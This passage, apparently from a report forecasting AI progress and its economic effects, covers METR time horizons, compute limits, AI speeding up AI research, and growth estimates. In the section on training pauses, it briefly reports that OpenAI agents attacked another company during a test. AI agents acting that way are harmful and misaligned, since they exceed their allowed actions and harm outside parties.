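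METR's tasks are also much tidier than most jobs. They come with clear instructions, can be scored automatically, and need no knowledge of a particular employer or its past projects. METR therefore compares its two-hour tasks to what a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours. Someone who already knows the project might need far less time.

Horizons also differ greatly between kinds of work. METR (2026) reports that they were about as long for mathematics as for software, but 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by looking at its screen. It estimated Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. A hundredfold gap is less than seven doublings, so if horizons in the fields that lag behind grew as fast as those in software, they would reach software's present level in about two to four years, though software horizons would also have grown by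 then. METR found similar exponential trends in several other fields, but it is much less clear that such trends exist for work that is hard to score.

Reliability is another weakness. Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of about four hours at 80% success. Reaching a working year would take nine doublings, or 36 months at four months per doubling and 63 months at seven. Many employers would want a success rate above 80%, and METR does not report a 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more tasks.

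### Real work inside AI companies

Technology writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that these measurements badly overstate what AI does in practice. He used figures that OpenAI and Google published in 2026 about their own staff's work to estimate that AI systems reached 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Forecasts based on METR's trend gave horizons 33 and 41 times as long. He also found that the 80% horizon at OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October than the trend predicted.

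Some of the gap arises because METR's figures are based on the time taken by skilled people new to a project, while an expert on that project might be up to ten times faster. That still leaves at least a threefold difference unexplained.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* also reports contrary evidence. From March to October 2026, the estimated success rate on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% to 46%. On tasks of four to eight hours it rose from 13% to 35%, so the October systems did better on these tasks than the March systems did on tasks half as long.

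Both accounts can be right, as a rough calculation shows. It fits METR's formula to each month's two success rates, using the midpoints of the two ranges (about 2.8 and 5.7 hours) as the task lengths.

| OpenAI's internal research tasks | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | About 50 minutes | About 2.2 hours |
| 80% horizon | About 13 minutes | About 16 minutes |

By these numbers, the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, while the 80% horizon barely changed. The systems got much better at long tasks but kept failing at a fair number of short ones. A fit to two points is crude, the 80% values lie far outside the measured range, and researchers may have given the systems harder work as they improved. Still, the October value matches Naam's estimate. Naam is probably right that an employer could not leave the systems to do most of this work unsupervised in late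 2026, but his figures do not show that progress had stalled.

### Other measures of progress

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, combines scores on many standard tests into the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4 scored about 126, GPT-5 scored 150, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 167 in September 2026. Epoch found that the best score rose by about 15 points a year after April 2024, nearly twice as fast as before. Its later estimate, using data to September 2026, is 14 points a year.

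Naam describes a rule of thumb that five points on the index correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. Fifteen points a year would mean three doublings, or one every four months, in line with Kokotajlo's estimate. But observers derived the rule from models that METR had already tested, so the agreement isn't independent support for that estimate.

The cause of the acceleration in 2024 is uncertain. Epoch AI tested for the acceleration by fitting several curves, including one with separate straight lines for reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. If that curve is right, progress sped up because developers found a new technique, and it could slow once they have used up the easy gains. *METR Time Horizons*, a 2026 forum post, similarly predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, because reasoning models depend on reinforcement learning, a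 form of training by trial and reward. Developers could expand this training quickly while it used little of their computing power, but they cannot keep doing so once it takes a sizeable share.

Individual benchmarks now become obsolete quickly. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems that Epoch released in July 2025, when the best system solved about 5%. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% and Epoch had declared the test exhausted, according to the Chinese outlet QbitAI. The two scores are not exactly comparable, because Epoch corrected the problems and cut their number from 50 to 43 in between. Sarma and colleagues note that leading benchmarks often last less than two years, and fourteen months is quick even by that standard.

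These results fit the older pattern in which AI progresses fastest on tasks with a clear score. High scores have not fully carried over to ordinary work. Kelly Hong tested six models on tasks that Epoch's staff do (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026). None of them met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two at the top of its index.

### Whether money, power or chips will run out

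Developers have improved AI largely by using more computation, both to train models and to run them. Convergence Analysis' *Pathways to short TAI timelines*, which assesses whether transformative AI could arrive by 2035, lists the main obstacles to continuing this way as investment, electricity, training data, and the limits of language models themselves. It concludes that such bottlenecks will appear eventually but may come after transformative AI has arrived.

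Money will probably run short before anything else. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, 77% more than in 2025, according to a count in Tom's Hardware. Five more years of growth at that rate would take their yearly spending to more than $12 trillion, roughly a tenth of the world's yearly output. Investors would not pay for that without enormous revenue from AI, and customers' budgets limit how large that revenue can get. Still, Benjamin Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that sales at the leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an eightfold yearly rate in early 2026.

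Electricity is a constraint on a similar timescale. In September 2026 Epoch AI ranked Colossus 2 as the largest AI data centre in operation, at about 946 megawatts. If the largest site's power demand doubled every year, it would reach about 970 gigawatts after ten years, roughly twice the average electricity use of the United States. Developers can spread the work over many sites, but power stations and transmission lines still take years to build. Chip factories also take years to build, and the most advanced chips come mainly from Taiwan.

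Growth in computation will therefore probably slow before 2036, most likely around 2030 or soon after. If the horizon doubles every four months, it will have passed a working year by then, and if it doubles every seven months, it will be close. Progress could continue despite the slowdown, because researchers keep finding ways to get more from the same chips. If AI can speed up that work, the effect will matter most after spending levels off.

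### When AI research would speed itself up

Research feedback means that AI systems speed up the research that produces better AI systems. The usual model starts with a software level *A*, for example how much useful work an AI system does with a fixed amount of computation. Its growth rate depends on the research effort *E*:

growth rate of A = E^λ · A^(−β)

The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much additional effort helps. Doubling the effort multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, which is usually less than two because researchers get in each other's way or duplicate work. The exponent β (beta) measures how much harder discoveries become. Each doubling of the software level divides the growth rate by 2^β.

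Suppose AI does the research, so that effort grows in proportion to the software level. Replacing *E* with *A* makes the growth rate proportional to A^(λ−β). If λ is larger than β, each improvement makes the next one come sooner. If they are equal, the growth rate stays constant. If λ is smaller, growth slows even though AI does all the research.

A small difference between λ and β has large effects over a decade. Suppose the first doubling takes a year. If λ exceeds β by 0.2, each doubling takes 13% less time than the one before, and the model reaches infinity in less than eight years, though real systems would hit some physical limit first. If λ is 0.2 below β, each doubling takes 15% longer than the one before, which leaves between six and seven doublings in ten years, compared with ten if λ and β were equal. That is still roughly a hundredfold improvement, so research feedback can matter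 a great deal even without an explosion.

Researchers can estimate the ratio of λ to β from past growth rates. If software improved at a steady rate while effort grew steadily, the gains from additional effort must have cancelled the rising difficulty, so the ratio equals the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. If, for illustration, software became three times as efficient each year while effort doubled, the ratio would be log 3 / log 2, or about 1.6, and feedback would accelerate. But if effort includes the computing power for experiments, it may have grown fourfold each year. The ratio would then be log 3 / log 4, or about 0.8, and feedback would fade.

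Much of the disagreement is about how to count that computing power. AI systems can supply more ideas and code, but not more chips to test them on. If effort depended equally on researchers and computing power, and computing power stayed fixed, effort would grow only with the square root of the software level. Acceleration would then require λ to be more than twice β. People who expect an explosion reply that better researchers need fewer experiments, or can learn as much from small ones.

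### What the companies have measured

Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude, its AI model, "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings. The share is also a poor measure of how much Claude speeds up research. If that 26% of the work took no time and the rest went no faster, research would be only about 1.35 times as fast. But Claude also helps with work that people lead, so the total effect could be larger.

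OpenAI announced the same month that it had built an "automated research intern", by which it means a system that does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities. Over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed human intervention, according to Help Net Security. In OpenAI's November figures, agents succeeded on their own 79% of the time when monitoring training runs, but only 25% of the time when writing code for the systems that run finished models.

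Employees' estimates are much higher and much less reliable. In informal polls in October, Anthropic staff with access to its best internal model put their productivity at about 12 times what it would be without AI. METR considered this very weak evidence, since people put little effort into their answers and one person's gain does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. In a wider survey, METR (2026) found that participants typically thought AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. The AI Futures Project cites a METR study that found a gain of only 1.04 to 1.2 times. METR thought that result was too low because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part.

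The best evidence so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent about 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data, including test scores for unreleased models, and interviewing its staff. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks, but that the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3.

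METR was confident that faster growth in training compute alone did not explain Anthropic's acceleration. Its best guess was that AI caused about 80% of it, mostly by assisting human researchers. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, broadly agreed but wrote that it was hard to say exactly how much AI had helped. He also said, in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), that METR had concluded AI could not yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

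These findings go beyond what Anthropic told the public in its August risk report, where it put the gain in research speed at less than a factor of two. In a confidential version of the report, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and called a figure above two plausible, according to the commentator Brinsa (2026) in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the confidential version.

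Outsiders cannot check most of this because Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. There are also other explanations for the acceleration. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's own caveats that the index may overstate the real improvement because it covers easily checked tasks, and that progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow. Naam adds that Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appeared to explain much of the acceleration.

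Public models show no comparable change. From GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, the best score on Epoch's index rose by about 16 points a year, close to the rate since 2024. Anthropic's experience may be unusual, or the effect may so far be visible mainly in unreleased models.

AI is probably speeding up AI research meaningfully, but a doubling of the pace does not show that λ exceeds β. Giving researchers a powerful new tool would make the growth rate jump whether or not λ exceeds β. If it does, the rate would then keep climbing even without faster growth in computation; otherwise, it would settle at its new level. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop further progress over the next 12 months, but had little confidence in that finding.

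Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic and others nevertheless wrote in a September 2026 paper that some tentative extrapolations suggest AI could automate months-long research projects by mid-2028. That date is close to the one a four-month doubling time gives for a one-year horizon, and it is subject to the same doubts about messy work and reliability.

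### Pauses in training

In 2026 AI companies paused some of their own work for safety reasons. In August, after its agents attacked another company during a test, OpenAI announced that it had taken a two-week break from the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release. It also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. In September, after another incident, OpenAI announced a broader pause on training, testing and running its most capable models with access to tools, and it later shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

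On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also urged the whole industry to slow down. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while President Trump and Jensen Huang, the head of the chip designer Nvidia, disagreed. So far the pauses have delayed development by weeks. Anthropic itself finished training runs for two unreleased models between August and October, and by November Epoch was testing GPT-6.2 Astra.

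A delay of weeks hardly matters to a ten-year forecast, and even a long pause may matter less than it seems. If the horizon kept doubling every four months except during the pause, development would have to stop completely for more than eight years to delay a one-year horizon beyond the end of 2036. At seven months per doubling, it would have to stop for six and a half years. Halving the pace for the whole period would not cause that much delay in either case, since the seven doublings needed would take 56 or 98 months.

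A halt in training would probably also delay progress by less time than the halt lasted. Companies could keep building data centres and looking for better methods, then use both when training resumed. If only some companies or countries stopped, the others would continue and might catch up.

Pauses would matter much more if progress were already slowing for other reasons. With a doubling time of 15 months, the horizon would reach a working year around the start of 2035, and a two-year halt would move that beyond 2036. A long halt would also weaken research feedback, because there would be no better systems to speed up the next round of research. Such a halt would probably require an agreement that the United States and China could both verify, since neither would want to stop for years while the other continued.

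## From capable systems to economic growth

However fast AI systems improve, they raise national output only when people use them for work that makes up a large part of the economy. Economists estimate the effect by multiplying together their estimates for each step between AI capability and output. Their results for the next decade range from less than 1% extra output to unprecedented growth.

### Acemoglu's calculation

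Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate in economics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), made the best-known cautious estimate in *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2025). He used a version of Hulten's theorem, which holds for small changes. When a task gets cheaper, productivity across the economy rises by the task's share of total costs times the saving. If a task accounts for 10% of costs and becomes 20% cheaper, productivity rises by about 2%. Acemoglu therefore needed three numbers, which he took from earlier studies:

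- Tasks that AI could do or greatly speed up make up about 20% of the American economy. Researchers at OpenAI and the University of Pennsylvania had rated job tasks for this in 2023.
- Firms will find it profitable to automate about 23% of those tasks within ten years. This figure comes from an MIT study of computer vision.
- The average saving is about 15% of a task's cost. In two experiments, on writing and on customer support, AI assistants saved an average of 27% of labour costs, and labour is a little over half of total costs.

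Multiplying them gives 0.20 × 0.23 × 0.15, or a gain of about 0.7% in total factor productivity (output per combined unit of labour and capital) over the decade. That is 0.07 percentage points a year. Acemoglu expected output to rise slightly more, by roughly 1%, because firms would also invest more. He then cut the productivity figure to just over 0.5%, because the experiments had covered tasks that are easy to learn and later gains would have to come from harder ones.

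The arithmetic is correct, but the inputs are dated. The experiments used AI systems from 2022 and earlier, and the profitability figure is for image-recognition software. In *Will AI transform economic growth?*, a podcast from CEPR, a European network of economists, Anton Korinek of the University of Virginia replies that the estimate reasonably described the AI of 2024. The formula also leaves out new products and faster science.

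Suppose instead that AI handles half of all tasks by value at half the cost. The formula then gives 0.5 × 0.5, or 25% extra growth over ten years, which is 2.3% a year. The formula is only approximate for a change this large. If the economy uses tasks in fixed proportions, the same output costs a quarter less, so the same resources can produce a third more, which is 2.9% a year over the decade. With either figure added to its usual 3%, the world economy would grow about as fast as in the 1960s or slightly faster. Growth would come near 30% only if firms made the whole change within a single year.

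### Estimates in between

Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel applied Acemoglu's formula in 2024 using inputs from their own reading of the evidence. Their median estimate was that AI would add 0.68 percentage points a year to productivity growth, about ten times Acemoglu's estimate, within a range of 0.07 to 1.24. When they assumed that AI would raise productivity as much as electricity or the computer had, their estimate was 0.8 to 1.3 points a year.

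The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of 38 mostly rich countries, has published several estimates of how much AI could raise productivity growth. *Miracle or Myth?* puts the gain in total factor productivity at 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year. *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies* covers output per worker in the seven largest rich democracies. According to Conversable Economist's *AI and future growth* (2026), that paper estimates a gain of 0.2 to 0.4 points a year if adoption is slow, and up to 1.3 points if AI becomes more capable and spreads as fast as mobile phones did. Productivity in these countries had been growing by 0.6% a year, so the highest estimate would roughly triple the rate.

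Countries that are slow to use AI may still benefit from it, because imports get cheaper when other countries produce them with AI. *AI meets trade* (2026), an OECD paper that includes this effect, estimates that AI would add 0.1 to 0.95 percentage points a year to growth in income per head, depending on the country. European Central Bank staff expect 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points of productivity growth from AI in the euro area, or about half that if adoption is slower, according to Key4biz's *AI, Bce*.

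Anthropic's *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* cites a higher estimate of about 1.5 percentage points a year, by the Goldman Sachs economists Joseph Briggs and Devesh Kodnani. In Anthropic's own most extreme scenario, output is 32% higher by 2030, or about 7% a year if the gain came over four years.

| Estimate | Extra growth a year (points) | Extra output or productivity after ten years |
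|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 0.07 | 0.7% |
| European Central Bank staff, euro area | 0.3–0.4 | 3–4% |
| *Miracle or Myth?* | 0.25–0.6 | 2.5–6% |
| Aghion and Bunel, Acemoglu's formula | 0.07–1.24 | 0.7–13% |
| OECD, G7 countries | 0.2–1.3 | 2–14% |
| Briggs and Kodnani | 1.5 | 16% |
| Half of all tasks at half the cost | 2.3 | 25% |

The rows mix total factor productivity with output per worker, so small differences between them mean little. The gap between all of them and explosive growth is much larger. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) attributes most of that gap to different assumptions about capability. High forecasts assume AGI, while low ones consider only recent models and gradual adoption. Both kinds of forecast are therefore conditional, and each could be right if its assumptions hold.

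### What explosive growth would require

*Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) uses the same 30% threshold for explosive growth but measures it from the previous peak in world output, so a rebound after a disaster doesn't count. Growth of 30% a year would multiply output by 13.8 over ten years, compared with 1.4 at 3.5% a year.

Growth could stay at 30% for long only if AI substituted for nearly all human labour and people reinvested the output in more AI and research. Making existing tasks cheaper would not be enough. At present, an economy can build more machines but cannot quickly produce more workers, so each additional machine adds less output than the one before. AI that does a worker's job would remove this limit, because factories could produce it too.

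A simple model makes the condition exact. Output *Y* depends on the level of technology *A* and on everything that investment can increase, *K*:

Y = A · K^d

Technology improves through research, as in the model of research feedback, where λ measured how much additional effort helps and β how quickly discoveries get harder. The difference is that *A* now stands for technology in the whole economy. If research effort grows in step with output, growth speeds up when

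d + λ/β > 1.

Suppose output doubles and people invest twice as much in both capital and research. Today *d* is about 0.3, since labour accounts for the other 0.7, so doubling capital raises output by a factor of 2^0.3, or 1.23. For the American economy, Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated λ/β at about 0.32, so doubling research eventually raises technology by a factor of 1.25. Together these multiply output by 1.54, which is less than the original doubling, so each round of growth is smaller than the last.

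If AI can replace workers, investment can increase labour as well, and *d* rises to about 1. The same doubling of investment then multiplies output by 2 × 1.25, or 2.5, and the next round is larger. Even with some diminishing returns, growth would accelerate as long as *d* stayed above 0.68.

This also explains why faster AI research might not dramatically raise growth on its own. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) reviews models of this kind and concludes that fully automating production would do so even without automated research. Automating research as well would speed up the change. With λ/β at 0.32, research feedback across the whole economy fades unless investment in production reinforces it. The ratio could be higher for AI software, but growth would still depend on using better software to raise output.

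The condition doesn't include a date, and someone has to build the AI workforce first. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate its cost from the computation a human brain performs, about 10^15 operations a second. At 2023 hardware prices, that much computing capacity cost about $15,000 per AI worker. In a version of the model with no technological progress, growth exceeds 30% a year if society invests at least 20% of its output, an ordinary investment rate. But if the brain performs ten times as many operations, the cost rises to $150,000 per worker, and society would have to invest everything it produced to grow that fast.

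Even if Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta spent all of the $725 billion they planned for 2026 on hardware, it would buy only about 48 million AI workers at $15,000 each, compared with more than 3 billion human workers worldwide. Erdil and Besiroglu expect hardware prices to halve every two and a half years, so the same money would buy 16 times as much hardware after a decade. But their $15,000 figure doesn't include robots, and a single industrial welding robot cost around $100,000.

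Erdil and Besiroglu estimate about even odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth by the end of the century. Many of their replies to the objections depend on that long timeframe.

### Tasks that stay slow

In the 1960s the economist William Baumol pointed out that a string quartet needs as many musicians and minutes as it did in Beethoven's time. As other work becomes more productive, activities like this take up a growing share of spending and hold back overall growth. Meanwhile, the sectors that become more productive can shrink as a share of the economy. Farming employed about 40% of American workers in 1900 and employs under 2% now, so doubling its productivity today would barely affect total output.

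Aghion and two co-authors applied this idea to AI in 2018. They showed that an economy could automate nearly everything and still grow at a limited rate, because the remaining tasks are essential. How much that matters depends on the share of tasks that AI cannot do, *f*, and on the elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ (sigma). At σ = 0, tasks are needed in fixed proportions, and a higher value means that more of one task can partly make up for less of another. If AI can do unlimited amounts of everything else, output rises by a factor of

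(1/f)^(1/(1−σ)).

| Tasks AI cannot do | σ = 0 | σ = 1/3 | σ = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 2.8 times | 4 times |
| 25% | 4 times | 8 times | 16 times |
| 10% | 10 times | 32 times | 100 times |

When AI does 90% of tasks, everyone can work on the remaining 10%, so each of those tasks gets ten times as many people. This gives the tenfold gain in the first column. Any further gain comes from replacing some of the scarce human work with plentiful AI work.

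Erdil and Besiroglu use the hundredfold figure to argue that growth could be explosive even if humans still filled essential roles. Studies of how easily capital replaces labour in the United States put σ between 0.45 and 0.87, which supports the right-hand column. But nobody has measured how easily an accountant's output could make up for a missing nurse or electrician. The formula also assumes that displaced workers move into the remaining jobs and do them well. AI would also be limited, and if it increased the input to each automated task only tenfold, output could not rise more than tenfold. Erdil and Besiroglu acknowledge this last problem and concede they have no good information about *f*.

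Even the first column contains very large gains, so the speed of automation matters as much as its final extent. A tenfold rise in output means growth of 26% a year if it takes ten years and 6% a year if it takes forty. Erdil and Besiroglu respond to the objection that automation will be slow by arguing that 30 to 40 years is about the longest it could plausibly take once AI starts to affect the economy. A transition that slow may still allow explosive growth this century, but it would probably rule it out before 2036.

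Bottlenecks also delay most of the growth until late in the process of automation. Suppose that tasks are needed in fixed proportions and AI takes over 5% of the original tasks each year. Output grows by about 5% in the first year. Annual growth first passes 30% in the seventeenth year, and output doubles in the nineteenth, when the unautomated share falls from 10% to 5%. If AI took over 10% of the original tasks each year, growth would first pass 30% in the seventh year, when AI would be doing 70% of all tasks. Explosive growth by 2036 therefore requires nearly full automation of the world economy, including physical work, by the early or middle 2030s.

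### Physical limits and regulation

Energy and land leave a lot of room for growth. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that the sunlight reaching Earth carries about a thousand times as much energy as people use. Only about 1.5% of habitable land is built up, so output could rise almost a hundredfold before land ran short, even with no gain in efficiency. That would allow about 17 years of growth at 30% a year.

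Construction speed is a tighter constraint. China's economy grew by about 10% a year for long periods and by about 15% in its best years. Erdil and Besiroglu think AI could help double that peak rate, to about 30%. But China was copying methods that richer countries had developed, and it never had to build 30% more power stations, mines and factories every year. Power lines also need land and permits, which faster engineering does not provide.

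They use past bottlenecks to roughly estimate the probability of a new one. World growth has become about thirty times faster since the first farming societies, and one new bottleneck appeared in that time, the slowdown in population growth. Using a version of Laplace's rule, they get a 40% chance that another will appear before growth becomes ten times faster. They then lower this estimate on theoretical grounds, partly because *d* seems to be well above the 0.68 that acceleration requires. That reduction is hard to justify if land or energy becomes scarce, because today's value of *d* comes from a world in which neither is.

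Governments could slow AI by restricting large training runs, limiting which data developers may use, or requiring people to make certain decisions in hospitals and courts. Erdil and Besiroglu doubt that such rules would last, because countries that kept them would give up so much wealth and military power. They point to England, which once banned skilled workers from emigrating and manufacturers from exporting machinery. Smugglers took both abroad from the 1780s, and Parliament had abandoned the policy by the 1840s. But a law that delayed AI by only a few years could still prevent explosive growth by 2036. Rules that require people to take part also raise *f*, even if AI can do the work.

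Poor statistics are unlikely to hide explosive economic growth. One study that Erdil and Besiroglu cite found that counting free online content would have added only 0.03 percentage points a year to American growth between 1995 and 2014. AI might produce more free goods than the early internet did, but the error would have to be several hundred times larger to hide growth of 30% a year.

### Wide but shallow use

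Official forecasts do not yet show explosive growth. In December 2026 the OECD expected the world economy to grow by 3.2% that year and 3.3% in each of the next two, according to The Business Times' *OECD lifts global growth forecasts as economy weathers energy shock*. AI contributes to these figures mainly through investment. A new data centre counts as output when a company builds it, whether or not anyone uses it productively. The OECD's *Productivity growth in a challenging global environment* suggests that recent gains in output per worker may come partly from additional AI equipment.

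Use of AI is growing more slowly than investment in it. An OECD survey of nearly 70,000 adults in 62 countries, conducted with Google and the polling firm Ipsos, found that in most OECD and G20 countries, 60% to 75% of people used generative AI at least occasionally, but fewer than 10% used it for work every day (Nairametrics, *AI use at work remains below 10% despite global adoption surge*, 2026). The OECD called this adoption "shallow" (Common Dreams, *‘A Pretty Doom and Gloom Scenario’*). Its chief economist, Stefano Scarpetta, said that most firms using AI had not reorganised their work around it (The Straits Times, *OECD hikes global growth outlook despite energy shock*).

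The OECD estimates that AI adoption so far could add 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points to yearly productivity growth. Little of this potential gain has shown up in the data. Achieving it depends on wider and more intensive use (Xinhua, *Global economic growth projected at 3.2 pct in 2026*, 2026).

Large firms use AI far more than small ones. In 2025, 52% of firms with at least 250 employees in OECD countries used AI, compared with 20% of all firms with ten or more, according to WAM's *AI adoption accelerates across OECD; major gaps persist among businesses and generations* (2026). The gap between large firms and those with fewer than 50 employees grew from 23 percentage points in 2023 to 35 in 2025. Small firms said they had too little money, too few skilled staff and trouble connecting AI to their existing systems.

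In the US Census Bureau's regular survey of American firms, the share using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months on the same question, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* and Alex Tabarrok in *AI and Employment* (both 2026). At that pace, about 80% of firms would use AI by late 2036. But such shares depend heavily on the question asked. A World Bank figure cited by Nairametrics puts the share of American firms using AI at about 40% in 2025. And a firm can count as a user when a few employees occasionally ask a chatbot for help.

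Profits give some indication of how deeply companies use AI. The consulting firm McKinsey reported in *The state of AI in 2026* that 40% of companies with annual revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share of firms reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. The true share could be lower, because companies may be reluctant to admit that an expensive project has earned nothing. But some gains may go to customers through lower prices instead of appearing as profit.

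Saving time with AI also does not necessarily increase output. More than half of euro-area workers use AI in their jobs, and the typical user reports saving about three hours a week, according to a speech by the European Central Bank's vice-president covered by Key4biz. If half of all workers saved three hours of a 38-hour week and used all of that time to produce more, output would see a one-time rise of about 4%. In practice, workers spend some of that time checking the AI's work, waiting for colleagues or taking longer breaks.

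AI is unusually good at writing code, but gains in coding have only partly carried through to finished software. *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (MIT Sloan, 2026) describes research by Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang, who found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, without a corresponding rise in downloads. A release also needs people to decide what to build, review the code and test it.

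A rough calculation shows how a bottleneck could produce these numbers. If writing code were 36% of the work behind a release, and AI made that part 2.8 times as fast while the rest stayed the same, developers could finish about 30% more releases. Even instant coding would allow only about 56% more. For larger gains, AI would have to take over the other steps too. The flat downloads suggest that demand is limited too, since people have only so much use for another app.

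### How long reorganisation took before

Economists call electricity and the computer general-purpose technologies, meaning they improve over time and are useful in most industries. Both took decades to raise productivity, mainly because firms had to change how they worked.

Thomas Edison opened his first commercial power station in New York in 1882, but in 1899 electric motors still provided less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. They passed half only around 1919. At first many owners replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor and kept everything else. The motor turned a long overhead shaft, which drove each machine by a belt, so the machines had to stand near the shaft and all ran at the same time. This saved some fuel but did little to raise output.

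The larger gains came when each machine had its own small motor. Managers could then arrange machines in the order of the work, on a single floor, and stop one without stopping the others. That often meant building a new factory, which wasn't worth doing until the old one wore out. Manufacturing productivity grew by about 5% a year in the 1920s, roughly forty years after Edison's power station. The economic historian Paul David used this history in 1990 to explain why computers had so far done little for growth.

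His explanation held up well. IBM launched its personal computer in 1981, and six years later the economist Robert Solow joked that you could see the computer age everywhere except in the productivity statistics. American productivity growth sped up around 1995, from about 1.5% a year to nearly 3%, after companies had redesigned supply chains and offices around networks. It fell back about a decade later. So computers, one of the most important technologies of the century, added a little over one percentage point a year to productivity growth for about ten years, close to the top of the OECD's range for AI.

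Fourteen years passed between IBM's PC launch and the acceleration. The same lag after ChatGPT's release in late 2022 would put generative AI's acceleration around the end of 2036, and a lag as long as electricity's would put it in the 2060s.

There are good reasons to expect AI to be quicker than either. Most offices already have the computers and internet connections it needs, and a provider can improve its service for every customer overnight. AI systems can also help with installation, for example by connecting old databases or writing instructions for staff. New companies can organise themselves around AI from the start, as new factories did around small motors, and take business from firms that adapt slowly. If a system becomes good enough to replace a remote worker entirely, an employer may not need to redesign much.

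Other conditions could slow growth. Errors are expensive where someone is legally responsible for the result, and OpenAI's staff still find that agents fail at a fair number of short tasks. The European Central Bank gained more from tools built for particular tasks with its experts' knowledge than from general assistants, so some of the value requires slow, specialised work in each organisation. Automating physical jobs requires robots that factories do not yet mass-produce. Higher interest rates would make all this investment more expensive.

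The effect on growth therefore depends largely on whether AI remains a tool that each firm has to fit into its work or becomes able to replace workers. If it remains a tool, it would probably add between a few tenths of a percentage point and 1.5 points to yearly growth by the mid-2030s, with the larger gains arriving late in the decade. If it replaced most office workers, it could add several points a year, though the work it could not do would still hold growth far below 30%.

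## Mass job loss and a collapse in spending

If AI replaced most office workers, national output could rise while those workers lost much of their income. Citrini Research's *The Consequences of Abundant Intelligence* (2026), better known by its headline "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis", describes how that could lead to an economic crisis. Citrini, a small investment research firm, published the memo in February 2026 but wrote it as if looking back from June 2028, and calls it a scenario, not a prediction. Investors still took it seriously, and Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that it was partly to blame for a fall in share prices that week.

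### The steps of the spiral

1. In late 2025 coding tools become so good that companies can build rough copies of the software they used to rent. Software suppliers have to cut their prices, so they lay off staff and spend the savings on AI.
2. Other companies with many office workers do the same. One that spent $100 million a year on employees and $5 million on AI now spends $70 million and $20 million.
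3. Laid-off workers take worse jobs. A product manager who earned $180,000 a year drives for Uber and earns $45,000, and the extra drivers push down pay for the existing ones. People who still have office jobs save more in case they are next.
4. Consumer spending falls. AI agents that search for the lowest price also destroy the profits of delivery apps and card companies. Firms respond to weak sales by replacing more staff.
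5. In 2027 software companies default on loans from private investment funds. Life insurers hold many of these loans, regulators tighten the rules on them, and markets crash in November.
6. Well-paid borrowers with excellent credit records start to miss mortgage payments. House prices in San Francisco fall by 11% in a year.

In Citrini's scenario, unemployment is 10.2% by June 2028 and American shares are 38% below their peak of October 2026. Tax revenue falls just as more people need help, and politicians cannot agree on a response. Citrini calls this a loop with "no natural brake", because AI keeps improving even as the economy shrinks.

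The scenario depends heavily on how much office workers spend. Citrini estimates that they hold half of American jobs and account for about 75% of discretionary spending, and that losing 2% of office jobs would cut discretionary spending by 3–4%. But if 2% of typical office workers stopped all their discretionary spending, the national total would fall by only 1.5%. For the drop to reach 3–4%, the layoffs would have to hit the best-paid workers, or worried colleagues would have to cut back too.

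### Losing jobs faster than people find new ones

Suppose a share *s* of employed people lose their jobs each month and a share *f* of unemployed people find one. Unemployment then settles at

u = s / (s + f).

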